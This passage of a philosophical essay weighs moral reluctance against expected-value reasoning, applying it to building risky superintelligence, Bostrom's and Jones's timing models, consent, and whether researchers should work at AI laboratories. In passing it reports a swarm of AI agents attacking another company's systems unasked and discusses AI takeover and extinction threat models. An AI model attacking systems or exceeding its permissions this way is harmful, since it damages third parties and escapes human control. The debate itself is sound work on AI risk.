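Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially of its final part, doesn't support the lesson Bennett draws. There Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate plan to free Jim from a hut, which keeps Jim locked up much longer than necessary and exposes him to danger for the sake of an adventure. If Huck's sympathy were as wide and deep as Bennett says, one would expect him to have intervened sooner. The episode counts more against Huck than against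 Bennett's argument, which requires only a boy who behaves as Huck does on the river. But it is a fair warning that sympathy can be strong one day and give way to a friend's enthusiasm on another.

Huck's example also supports Jim's refusal less than it seems to. Huck sympathizes with the friend who will suffer if Huck does what he thinks is right, and nobody is begging him to turn that friend in. Smart could welcome this sympathy as a simple form of benevolence. Jim sympathizes with both the man he would shoot and the nineteen others, and if he consulted only his sympathy, he would probably shoot. His reluctance must come from something more specific, an aversion to killing a man himself.

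### How much a feeling can tell us

A feeling is evidence that an act is wrong only if people have it more often about wrong acts than about innocent ones. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an unfamiliar act is wrong. If he recoils from 80% of wrong acts and only 10% of innocent ones, then recoiling from this one should raise the chance to about 67%. If he instead recoils from 60% of innocent acts, perhaps because he dislikes anything new, it should rise only to 25%. The strength of his revulsion doesn't affect these results, which depend on how often it has been wrong.

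Berker's objection applies here too, because counting the false alarms requires knowing which acts are innocent. But people who disagree about Jim agree about many other acts, and can test repugnance against those. Nearly everyone now accepts that there is nothing wrong with marrying someone of another race, drinking the juice or firing a fake gun, and that slavery was wrong. Disgust at unfamiliar people and things does badly on this test. Sympathy for somebody who is about to be hurt does much better, though the case of the mother at the doctor's shows that it can mislead.

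To judge whether repugnance is evidence that an act is wrong, it also helps to know what makes the feeling change. If reluctance to push a man depends on whether one uses one's arms or a switch, it is partly a response to something morally irrelevant, but if it weakens when he asks to die, it is responding to something relevant. In the experiments on trust, people thought better of a stranger who would stab the injured soldier when the soldier wanted to die than when he didn't. Stabbing involves close contact in both cases, so their reactions can't have depended only on closeness.

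Jim's horror is good evidence that shooting bound men is normally very wrong, which the utilitarian never doubted. It is much weaker evidence about the one case in which shooting would save nineteen people, since he would almost certainly feel the same if it saved nobody. A deontologist will reply that the number saved shouldn't affect the feeling, because killing an innocent man is wrong in either situation. That may be so, but the deontologist has to defend that claim in some other way, because Jim would feel the same whether it was true or false.

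George has more reason to take his reluctance seriously and to try to say what it is about. It has presumably lasted through an awkward conversation with the older chemist, much worry about money and his wife's disagreement. He isn't recoiling from blood, and he knows chemistry too well to be frightened by its strangeness. He also gains nothing from the feeling, unlike a slave owner who finds the idea of freeing his slaves repugnant. If he finds that he can't stand the thought of what the chemicals do to people, he will have identified something real. But the older chemist has already agreed with him about that and is offering him the job because of it. The feeling is therefore better evidence that the research is wrong than that George should leave it to his rival.

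## Reluctance to build risky AI when the expected value looks favourable

George and the older chemist agreed that research into chemical weapons was harmful, and disagreed only about whether George should do it. Reluctance to build very powerful AI is harder to assess, because the same technology might cure most diseases or kill everyone. Some people remain reluctant even when shown a calculation in which the likely good outweighs the possible harm. A utilitarian may suspect them of squeamishness, as he suspected Jim.

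Smart anticipated a version of this problem in the ninth section of his half of Smart and Williams, where he names an ultra-intelligent machine among the moral problems of the future. The statistician I.J. Good had used the phrase in the 1960s for a machine that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Smart also says that a utilitarian must weigh even a small chance of human extinction, and he warns that one must be very sure before sacrificing the present for a dim future.

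That warning applies to both sides of the argument about AI. A company that risks everybody's life for a wonderful future seems to ignore it, but so does a government that withholds cures from today's patients to protect people who haven't been born. A utilitarian has to calculate the expected value of each choice to decide which is worse.

### The two sums

Suppose a powerful AI system brings a benefit *B* if things go well and a loss *L* if they end in catastrophe, which has probability *p*. The expected value of building it is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* and the value of never building it is zero, so building has the higher expected value when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good (*B* = 1, *L* = 9), the threshold is 10%. At a risk of 5%, the expected value of building is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5.

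People can also wait, instead of choosing between building now and never building. If success brings a benefit *B*, catastrophe brings a loss *L*, and waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe from *p* to *p′* but loses *c* in delayed benefits, then waiting is better than building now when (*p* − *p′*)(*B* + *L*) is greater than *c*. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 9, a wait that cuts the risk from 10% to 7% is better unless the delay loses more than 0.3, or three tenths of the whole benefit. Even at a 5% risk, where building now is clearly better than never building, a wait that brings the risk down to 4% is better if the delay loses less than 0.1. So proving that building has a positive expected value doesn't show that anyone should build this year, and a person who holds back may have compared building now with waiting.

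A single company also can't stop everyone else from building. Suppose a careful company's rivals will build regardless of what it does, and that the risk of catastrophe is 13% if it stays out and 11% if it joins them. The expected value is −0.3 if it stays out and −0.1 if it joins, though it would be zero if everyone stopped. An act-utilitarian would tell the company to join, which is more or less what the older chemist told George.

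### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did a lot to make the danger of superintelligence well known, has recently made one of the best cases for accepting that danger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. He points out that most people who ever lived are already dead, and that the rest of us will die within a few decades unless something changes.

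He considers only the interests of people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On average they have about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Success would then add 1,360 years and catastrophe would take away 40, so the threshold is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom generalises the sum to allow for better lives as well as longer ones, and his formula gives these limits on the risk that people should accept if the only alternative is never to build:

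| Years of life left if AI succeeds | Life as good as now | Life twice as good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching an AI with a 97% chance of killing everybody, since waiting might make it safer. On his figures, an average person has a one in 40 chance of dying in each year of waiting. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. If the risk is 80%, a reduction of half a point is enough, because someone who dies during the wait would probably not have survived the launch either. Bostrom finds that long waits are best only when the risk starts very high and safety research reduces it at a middling speed. Otherwise the best delay is usually a few years at most, because fast research soon makes the AI safer and very slow research reduces the risk too little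 to justify a long wait.

He then makes the model more cautious in several ways. He discounts years in the distant future, and he accounts for most people's unwillingness to toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Both changes favour longer waits in most cases, but not by enough to overturn his general result. He also thinks that safety researchers will learn most once they have the finished system. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they are able to build superintelligence and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

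However, Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. He says that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the people alive. But his model assumes that each person has a constant one in 40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%. In a population with an average of 40 years left to live, fewer than a fortieth die in the first year because most of the deaths come later. At the actual death rate, waiting a year when the risk is 20% is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, not 2. More people die per year of waiting as the population ages, so this correction matters most for the short delays that his advice concerns.

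Bostrom's warnings about how a pause could go wrong don't depend on these figures. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or into secret military programmes. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, making later progress dangerously sudden. Governments might need oppressive surveillance to enforce the pause, or might never end it. In the second sum, *p′* could be higher than *p*, and waiting would then delay the benefits of AI and also increase the danger.

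### Jones's forty years

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that AI could matter more than electricity or the internet and also be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In his models, a social planner decides whether to use AI (summarised in Markus' Academy, 2023). In the simplest version, from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; published in a journal in 2024), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and the planner has to choose when to switch it off.

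Suppose a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, and each year of running an AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Running the AI is then worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare (economists call this log utility), a planner who maximises expected welfare runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, and the chance that everyone has died by the end is 1 − *e*^−0.4, or 33%.

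Economists often assume that the value of extra consumption falls off faster than that. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a common choice, even infinite wealth would make people only a sixth better off than at the start. The planner then stops after about four and a half years, when consumption has risen by just over half and the cumulative risk of extinction is about one in 23. The growth rate and the annual risk are the same in both versions, so changing only the assumption about how much people gain from being rich is enough to lower the accepted risk from one in three.

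According to Bostrom's summary of Jones, the planner will accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. The gain and the loss are then both measured in years of life, and the gain doesn't shrink as people get richer.

Jones's critics have mainly questioned what he leaves out. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds safety research during a pause and economic growth without AI. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction, explaining that a coding error had made the program settle on the wrong optimum. The corrected results favoured a pause in some cases where the original results had not. Jones has moved on to how much to spend on making AI safer, the subject of one of the papers behind his talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

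*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that accepting risks of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is worrying if such people run AI companies.

### Who counts in the sum

Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* attracted a lot of criticism when he posted it on an online forum. A commenter who posts as habryka compares its outlook to that of someone willing to kill other people to go on living. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he says, they would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality, and we would probably not be here. Bostrom replies that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but he thinks it may be one part of a better view and that its implications are worth working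 out.

Another commenter objects that AI could do worse than kill everyone. Powerful people might make it obey them and use it to keep everyone else in servitude for ever. This would make *L* larger than 40 years. If one catastrophe in ten left people alive for 1,400 years in a condition as bad as the good outcome is good, the average loss would rise from 40 years to 180, and the threshold would fall from 97% to 88%. If half of all catastrophes were like this, it would fall to 65%. The objection is therefore serious only if such outcomes make up a large share of the failures, or would be far worse than success would be good.

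Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a ten-year delay gives up about a hundred-thousandth of its future, and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best from an impersonal point of view if they made extinction less likely. On that view, the main reason to hurry would be the risk of extinction from other causes during the delay.

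Smart thought that people who cared only about the present generation had limited vision, and he would presumably think the same of Bostrom's planner. So a utilitarian of Smart's kind has little ground to accuse a cautious developer of squeamishness, because his own theory seems to recommend great caution. The accusation comes more naturally from someone who counts only people alive now, or who thinks the risk is tiny.

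### Disagreement about the risk

Williams stipulated that Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, but nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat catastrophe as almost certain if people build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports Coxon's estimate, and also reports that Anthropic had recently raised its rating of the risk of its own models going off the rails from "very low" to "low". These judgements aren't all about the same event, but they fall on both sides of a 10% threshold.

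If *L* is nine times *B*, someone who refuses to build because she thinks the risk is 15% may be wrong, but she isn't squeamish. By her estimate, building has negative expected value. Even someone who thinks AI will probably turn out fine can reach this conclusion. Suppose she gives an 80% chance to the view that the risk is 2%, and a 20% chance to the view that it is 50%. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%, which is above the threshold. A colleague who hears only her best guess of about 2% will find her reluctance baffling.

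A critic could reply that her dread makes the gloomy view seem likely to her. That does happen, and her record of judging risks is relevant. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared a flood of fake news, and that the model now looks primitive. The column asks for better evidence before anyone acts on the next warning. One false alarm about a far weaker system is little evidence about superintelligence, but asking for evidence is the right response to somebody who may have overestimated a risk. Telling her that her feelings should count for little wouldn't answer her argument, because she hasn't included them in the expected value.

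People can still be squeamish about AI. If a programmer would be just as reluctant at a risk of one in a billion, and could name nothing else that troubled her, she would not be responding to the danger. She might just find thinking machines creepy. The best way to find out is to ask what would change her mind.

### Distrusting one's own arithmetic

A person can also accept that the expected value calculation favours building risky AI but doubt her ability to do such calculations reliably. Yudkowsky wrote about this in two 2008 blog posts, which make no appeal to squeamishness or to rules for their own sake.

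*Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* begins with the familiar pattern in which someone seizes power for the good of everybody and ends up serving himself. Yudkowsky suggests evolution may explain it. People who sincerely believed they would rule better than the present chief, and who then enjoyed the advantages of being chief, would have left more descendants. So the thought "it would be best for everyone if I broke this rule and took charge" may feel equally convincing whether or not it is true. He calls the human brain "corrupted hardware". He grants that killing one innocent person to save five might be right for minds without this defect, but he refuses to apply this reasoning to himself because he thinks no human could have the certainty the thought experiment assumes.

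In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky concludes that one should refuse to do some things even after working out that they are right. When a chain of reasoning ends in the murder of an innocent person, it is much more likely that the reasoning is mistaken than that the murder is justified. Smart's analogy of an almanac that is more reliable than a hasty navigator supports a similar conclusion, but Yudkowsky adds that the errors are likely to favour the reasoner's own interests.

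The founder of an AI company stands to become rich, famous and powerful if he concludes that the risk is low enough and that he is the right person to take it. He may be right, but his confidence is weak evidence that he is. An engineer who reaches the same conclusion but declines to act on it because she would profit too is being careful about her evidence, and it would be odd to call her squeamish.

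The risk of building AI by mistake grows when many companies estimate its expected value separately. Suppose that building is a mistake, and that each of ten companies has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it isn't. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, so the most optimistic company in effect decides for everyone. Their errors are probably correlated, since they read the same research, but a company that finds itself more optimistic than the others still has a reason to ask why.

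Yudkowsky's argument supports reluctance only up to a point. People should distrust a calculation in favour of murder or fraud because committing them for the common good has a long and dismal history. Superintelligence has no such record because nobody has built it before, and many technologies that frightened people did a lot of good. People who warn of disaster also have interests that could bias them, such as a following or a reputation for foresight. The argument also rules out some ways of opposing AI, since Yudkowsky thinks that people who conclude that sabotage or violence would save the human race should distrust their own reasoning. Bostrom lists such extremism among the ways campaigning for a pause could do harm.

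### A developer's case for going slower

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, even though he says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also has personal reasons to resent delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Amodei gives two reasons. First, AI systems now help to build their successors, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

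His proposal has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic promised to admit them whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states such as China. He isn't asking anyone to stop training models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

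This argument is the second calculation in words. Amodei gives no figure for the risk, but with *L* nine times *B*, even a delay that lost a tenth of the whole benefit would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one percentage point. His reason for slowing down now also fits Bostrom's view that time is most useful when there is a capable system to study. They disagree mainly about whether that stage has arrived. Amodei reaches his conclusion without claiming that building AI is wrong in itself.

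The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind welcomed Amodei's essay, but governments were less keen. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Chinese state media saw an attempt to hold China back. The Blaze suspects that the rules would protect established companies, which can afford them more easily than newcomers. That suspicion is a reason to examine Amodei's motives and the details of the rules, but it is a weaker objection to slowing down, since a proposal can benefit its author and still be correct.

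In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He says the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology, so they should ask how to build it as well as whether to. He still thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve its future ones.

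Others think this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international agreement. He believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. His group estimates that the longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

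If Lifland is right, the measures on offer would provide only a small part of the year or two that Amodei wants. Amodei could answer that a rule people will accept is more useful than a better one they would reject. They disagree about how fast the risk falls with time and what governments will agree to, and calling each other squeamish or reckless would not settle either question.

### Risk without consent

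Now suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 5%, that waiting wouldn't reduce it and that the expected value is favourable. A developer might still hesitate, because she would be exposing eight billion people to a 5% chance of death without asking them.

In Bostrom's analogy, the patient chooses the operation. A surgeon would be wrong to operate on a competent patient against his will, even with excellent odds. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the comments on Bostrom's paper that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and hands the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That seems a fair defence of the paper, but it also means a developer can't treat the paper's arithmetic as permission.

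The gamble isn't equally good for everyone, which is one reason to ask people. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, then on Bostrom's assumptions about what success would bring, a seriously ill woman with a 10% chance of dying within the year should accept a year's wait only if it lowers the risk by about 9 percentage points, while a reduction of less than a tenth of a point is enough for a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want AI sooner than the young and comfortable do. People also want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as a future for their grandchildren.

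Some of the people exposed to the risk have objected. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, and remarks that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone on whether he will live to 65. Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, quotes Coxon's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives", which is a complaint about consent as much as about the odds.

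However, it is impractical to require unanimous consent for every risk. Airlines fly over the houses of people who never agreed to it, and if each of them had a veto, there would be no air travel. People mostly accept such risks because they are tiny, because those who bear them also share the benefits, and because public authorities set the limits. A 5% chance of extinction is far too large to meet the first condition. Whether it meets the others depends on who would control the technology, and on whether governments had decided to allow it or had only failed to stop it.

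The utilitarian's best reply is that people also die because of delay. If 170,000 people die every day, a year spent asking for consent could mean up to 62 million preventable deaths, and the people who die in that year haven't agreed to wait. An expected toll of 5% of the world's population is about 410 million deaths, roughly as many as occur in six and a half years. These figures overstate the case for speed, because even a superintelligence couldn't prevent every death from its first day. But anyone who insists on consent still has to explain why some people should die waiting for it.

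She may answer that disease would kill those patients, whereas she herself would expose everyone else to the risk. Act-utilitarians reject this distinction, as they do when Jim says that Pedro would be the killer. Bostrom remarks that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies, which puts the whole world in the position of the captives, who will die anyway if Jim does nothing. But the captives have only minutes to live and are begging Jim to accept, whereas most people alive today have decades left.

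An act-utilitarian can give consent some weight as evidence, since people often know better than a planner what their remaining years are worth to them. A public that had no say might also resist the technology and make it more dangerous. Amodei says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and he counts the extra time for public debate as a benefit of going slower. But an act-utilitarian loses these reasons for seeking consent when nobody would learn anything more by asking. Someone who thinks that people have a claim not to have their lives staked without their agreement still has a reason to seek it, and that reason concerns those people rather than the developer's moral purity.

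This makes her reluctance easier to test than Jim's. Like the participants who cared whether the wounded soldier had asked to die, she should become less reluctant if the people at risk, or governments that truly represented them, understood the odds and asked her to go ahead. If she stayed just as reluctant, she would need some other reason for refusing.

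## Refusing to work at an AI laboratory

Thousands of people have to decide whether to work for a company that is trying to build a superintelligent machine, though few will ever decide whether to launch one. Suppose a leading laboratory offers a job to Hannah, a machine-learning researcher who thinks advanced AI could well kill everyone. She tells a friend who works there that she can't help build such a thing, and he answers that the laboratory will carry on without her. If she says no, the job will go to someone who thinks the danger is science fiction.

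The older chemist told George much the same. He and Hannah's friend need to claim only that things will go worse with somebody else in the job, which is a weaker claim than that the work does good.

### What the replacement argument needs

Hannah could lower the risk of catastrophe by making the laboratory's systems safer. She would also raise it, because a capable researcher helps the laboratory to move faster and leaves everyone less time to learn how to control what it builds. Her replacement would have both effects too. So on the act-utilitarian view, she should accept the job if the overall risk would be lower with her in it than with her replacement.

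If one unit of risk is a one-in-ten-million chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive, each unit means 800 expected deaths. If Hannah would remove 2 units and add 4, and her replacement would remove 1 and add 4, the risk rises by 2 units if she takes the job and by 3 if he does. She should accept, even though her work would do more harm than good. But if she is so good an engineer that she would add 6 units while still removing 2, the risk rises by 4 if she takes the job, and she should leave it to him, even though he is less careful.

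This assumes that somebody else will certainly fill the job. If the chance of that is *k*, refusing adds 3*k* units on average, and with the original figures Hannah should accept only if *k* is above two thirds. She might also do something useful elsewhere, such as safety research outside the laboratory. If that removed 1 unit, the two choices would be equally good even if the replacement were certain. And if Hannah takes the job, the man who would have replaced her may join a rival laboratory instead. If he fills a post there that would otherwise have stayed empty, he adds his 3 units anyway, and the total is 5 units instead of 3.

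Nobody can measure a one-in-ten-million change in the risk from AI, so everyone who makes this argument is guessing at all of these quantities. The older chemist at least knew George's rival, but Hannah's friend may not know who is next on the list.

### Why some people accept

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who raised the puzzle about Maria and Wilfred, made Hannah's choice in November 2025. He left Open Philanthropy, which makes charitable grants, to help Anthropic decide what character and values its AI model Claude should have. In an essay explaining the move, he gave a double-digit probability that this kind of technology will destroy humanity's future, and said that Anthropic might be the company that does it. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company build superintelligence yet, and that the only respectable reason to try is that somebody else will do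 it anyway.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, since others will build advanced AI anyway. A leading developer can study alarming behaviour in the newest models and publish what it finds, and governments may listen when it asks for regulation. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, though he warns that one also has to imagine what its staff would be doing instead. He is less sure of his conclusion than he would like to be.

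Carlsmith doesn't rest his decision on it, however. Working for a harmful company normally does harm, because employees usually add to whatever their employer is doing, but one person's work can push the other way. He also asks separately whether such a job is permissible when its results are good, and relies mostly on a strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows are right to work at these companies. A utilitarian wouldn't need to ask this separate question. Someone who shares George's scruples would want more than an intuition about respected colleagues, especially from a person about to join them.

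*Debate*, a written exchange on the forum LessWrong about whether it is ethical to work at companies that make AI more capable, covers a wider range of arguments. The two debaters, Ben and Lawrence, took sides at random and spent under two hours on it, so neither was necessarily giving his own opinion. Ben, who had to defend taking such jobs, accepted that the companies might cause extinction and looked for cases where joining could still be right. He argued that one was joining with a concrete plan for preventing the catastrophe, as some people in the Manhattan Project worked on making the atom bomb's engineering safer. A senior employee might also use the position to warn the public, or rise through the ranks and then resign loudly. He was more hesitant about joining just so that somebody opposed to extinction would have some power.

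A commenter complained that both debaters had missed the main point, which was that if careful people refuse to help the most careful company, a less careful one will lead the industry. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and the commenter would have joined too. Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb. The scientists couldn't have known this, so it doesn't show that they were wrong to join, but it is an awkward example for anyone whose argument relies on predicting what a rival will do.

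Employees who accept such jobs needn't be complacent. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that its staff truly believed AI could kill everyone, two colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with him. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of this above 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

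### Three sorts of reason for refusing

People who accept the replacement argument easily come to suspect the motives of anyone it fails to persuade. In an online discussion of alignment research funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one commenter objected to such work and suggested giving AI firm moral principles instead. Another accused the objector of substituting moral purity for thinking about causes. This second commenter argued that the Department of War would build its systems anyway, that the systems would be less safe if careful researchers stayed away, and that those who refused would therefore bring about what they feared for the sake of "the feeling of clean hands".

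Another defender of the research was gentler, and mentioned having once refused to help with an experiment on a living fly's brain because the fly might be suffering. This defender argued that the money was for basic science, not weapons.

The prediction about the Department of War may well be correct, and an objector should answer it. But the remark about clean hands is a claim about the objector's motive, and the only evidence for it was the objection itself. The person who made the remark had also credited the objector with moral seriousness. Whether such a charge is fair depends on why someone refuses. They may be acting on a prediction about consequences, an objection to taking part, or concern for their own record.

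Lawrence, who argued against joining, mostly gave reasons based on predicted consequences. He expected one more person to do little good, because high pay and status already attract too many people to the laboratories. He thought that safety work inside a company tends to become work that improves its products, and that ideas such as a pause in AI development become hard to think about there. He also believed there was plenty of useful work elsewhere, in independent research and in organisations that test AI systems, which struggle to hire. Ben doubted this. He guessed that the companies employed about 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and he saw no independent organisations that could take so many. He thought most of these researchers would otherwise go to an ordinary technology or trading company.

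Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic for almost two years and led a research infrastructure team, left because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he credits Anthropic with valuable safety research and some sacrifices, including a delay to the training of its next model. But he thinks that it has sped up the race by advancing the technology and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and that its distrust of competitors and of China has made cooperation harder. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing ahead as desirable. If that is right, Hannah can't estimate the effect of joining from a company's present policy alone, because the policy may change after she arrives.

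Zarkesh's criticism also applies to the premise that someone careless would take the place of anyone who refuses. A company that justifies racing by saying it can't trust its rivals has a reason to go on distrusting them. As Anthropic's rivals came to share more of its worries, Zarkesh found it harder to believe that his work was doing good.

A utilitarian cannot fairly call reasons like these squeamish, because they are claims about *r*, *s* and the replacement, even if they are mistaken. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. Someone who expects otherwise would need to dispute that forecast.

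International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon first decided only to leave, thinking "I can't be part of this anymore", and later concluded that his resignation could be useful. So he seems to have objected to taking part before predicting what leaving would achieve.

The clearest objection of this kind came from Mayrhofer, a security leader at Google. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* reports that he resigned after Google agreed to let the American military use its AI for classified work. He explained that he was a pacifist and had decided long ago not to work personally for militaries engaged in offensive warfare. George could have given almost the same explanation. The word "personally" refers to Mayrhofer's own part, as any refusal to take part must, but a pacifist who won't help to kill people is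 presumably concerned about the people who would be killed.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to the same agreement. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) he wrote that he couldn't stay "in good conscience". NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that he had gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. This effort suggests that he cared about more than avoiding any part in the agreement. Turner says that the agreement has no binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while Google says that it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight.

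The utilitarian can still reply to all three that somebody else will do the work if they refuse, so refusing doesn't help the victims. Hannah has a better answer to this than Jim had. The captives begged Jim to shoot, but only her prospective employers have asked Hannah to help build superintelligence. Turner told NDTV that the vast majority of American adults don't want it. If he is right, other people's wishes give her a reason to refuse. But those people would presumably also want her to take the job if it made them safer, so her objection is strongest when she doubts that it would.

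**Concern for one's own record.** Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in his letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, that he wanted to contribute in a way "that feels fully in my integrity" and hoped to study poetry. PC Gamer mocked the letter and wondered whether his stock had just vested.

Of the reasons these people gave, Sharma's wish most invites the charge of moral self-indulgence, because it is about the quality of his own life and work, but it doesn't prove the charge. He also wrote that the world was in peril and that he had often seen how hard it was, at the company and elsewhere, to let values govern actions. His work there had included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. People talk about themselves in farewell letters, and on Williams's account integrity means acting from what one most deeply cares about, which may be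 other people. The joke about the stock was a guess, but a relevant one, since what someone gives up by refusing is some evidence of their motive.

A person who cares about his record may also care about keeping a promise. In 2018 DeepMind and several well-known researchers, including Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean, pledged not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. In a shorter post under the same title as his essay, Turner, writing as turntrout, says that those who signed and stayed on after the military agreement could honestly explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit. Dean has since left Google, and Turner thinks he honoured his pledge by leaving, though he admits there is no public evidence that Dean left because of the agreement. Someone who quits to keep such a promise cares about his record partly because other people relied on his word. The charge of self-indulgence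 clearly fits only someone who mainly wants his record to look good, as Gerald did when he turned down the weapons job.

### When many people refuse together

"Someone else will do it" may be true when any one person refuses, but it may not hold if everyone who is considering refusing does so.

Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for 100 posts at a laboratory, and 300 of them are careful. If the laboratory hires at random, about 30 of its staff will be careful. If all 300 careful people refuse, it fills every post from the other 700 and has no careful staff. Its work isn't slowed, but it loses whatever safety those 30 would have brought. The number of staff falls only if more than 900 people refuse, and each refusal beyond 900 leaves another post empty.

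| People who refuse | Posts filled | Careful staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | about 30 |
| The 300 careful people | 100 | 0 |
| Those 300 and 650 others | 50 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, it is worse for only the conscientious to refuse than for no one to refuse, but the work stops if nearly everyone refuses. Similarly, what each of Smart's wartime householders should do depended on what the others would do. In one respect the figures understate the effect of refusing, since laboratories can't replace their best people as easily as they can fill an ordinary post. A few dozen people who know how to train the largest models might slow a company down if they left together.

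Ben noticed the opposite problem with joining. If everyone who opposed a dangerous organisation joined it to do good from inside, they might become half its workforce and do much of the work they wanted to stop. He suggested that such people together should never supply as much as 5% of its resources. Hannah's friend can say that one more careful person makes the laboratory safer, but if he says it to every careful person, he is recommending a policy and has to defend its results.

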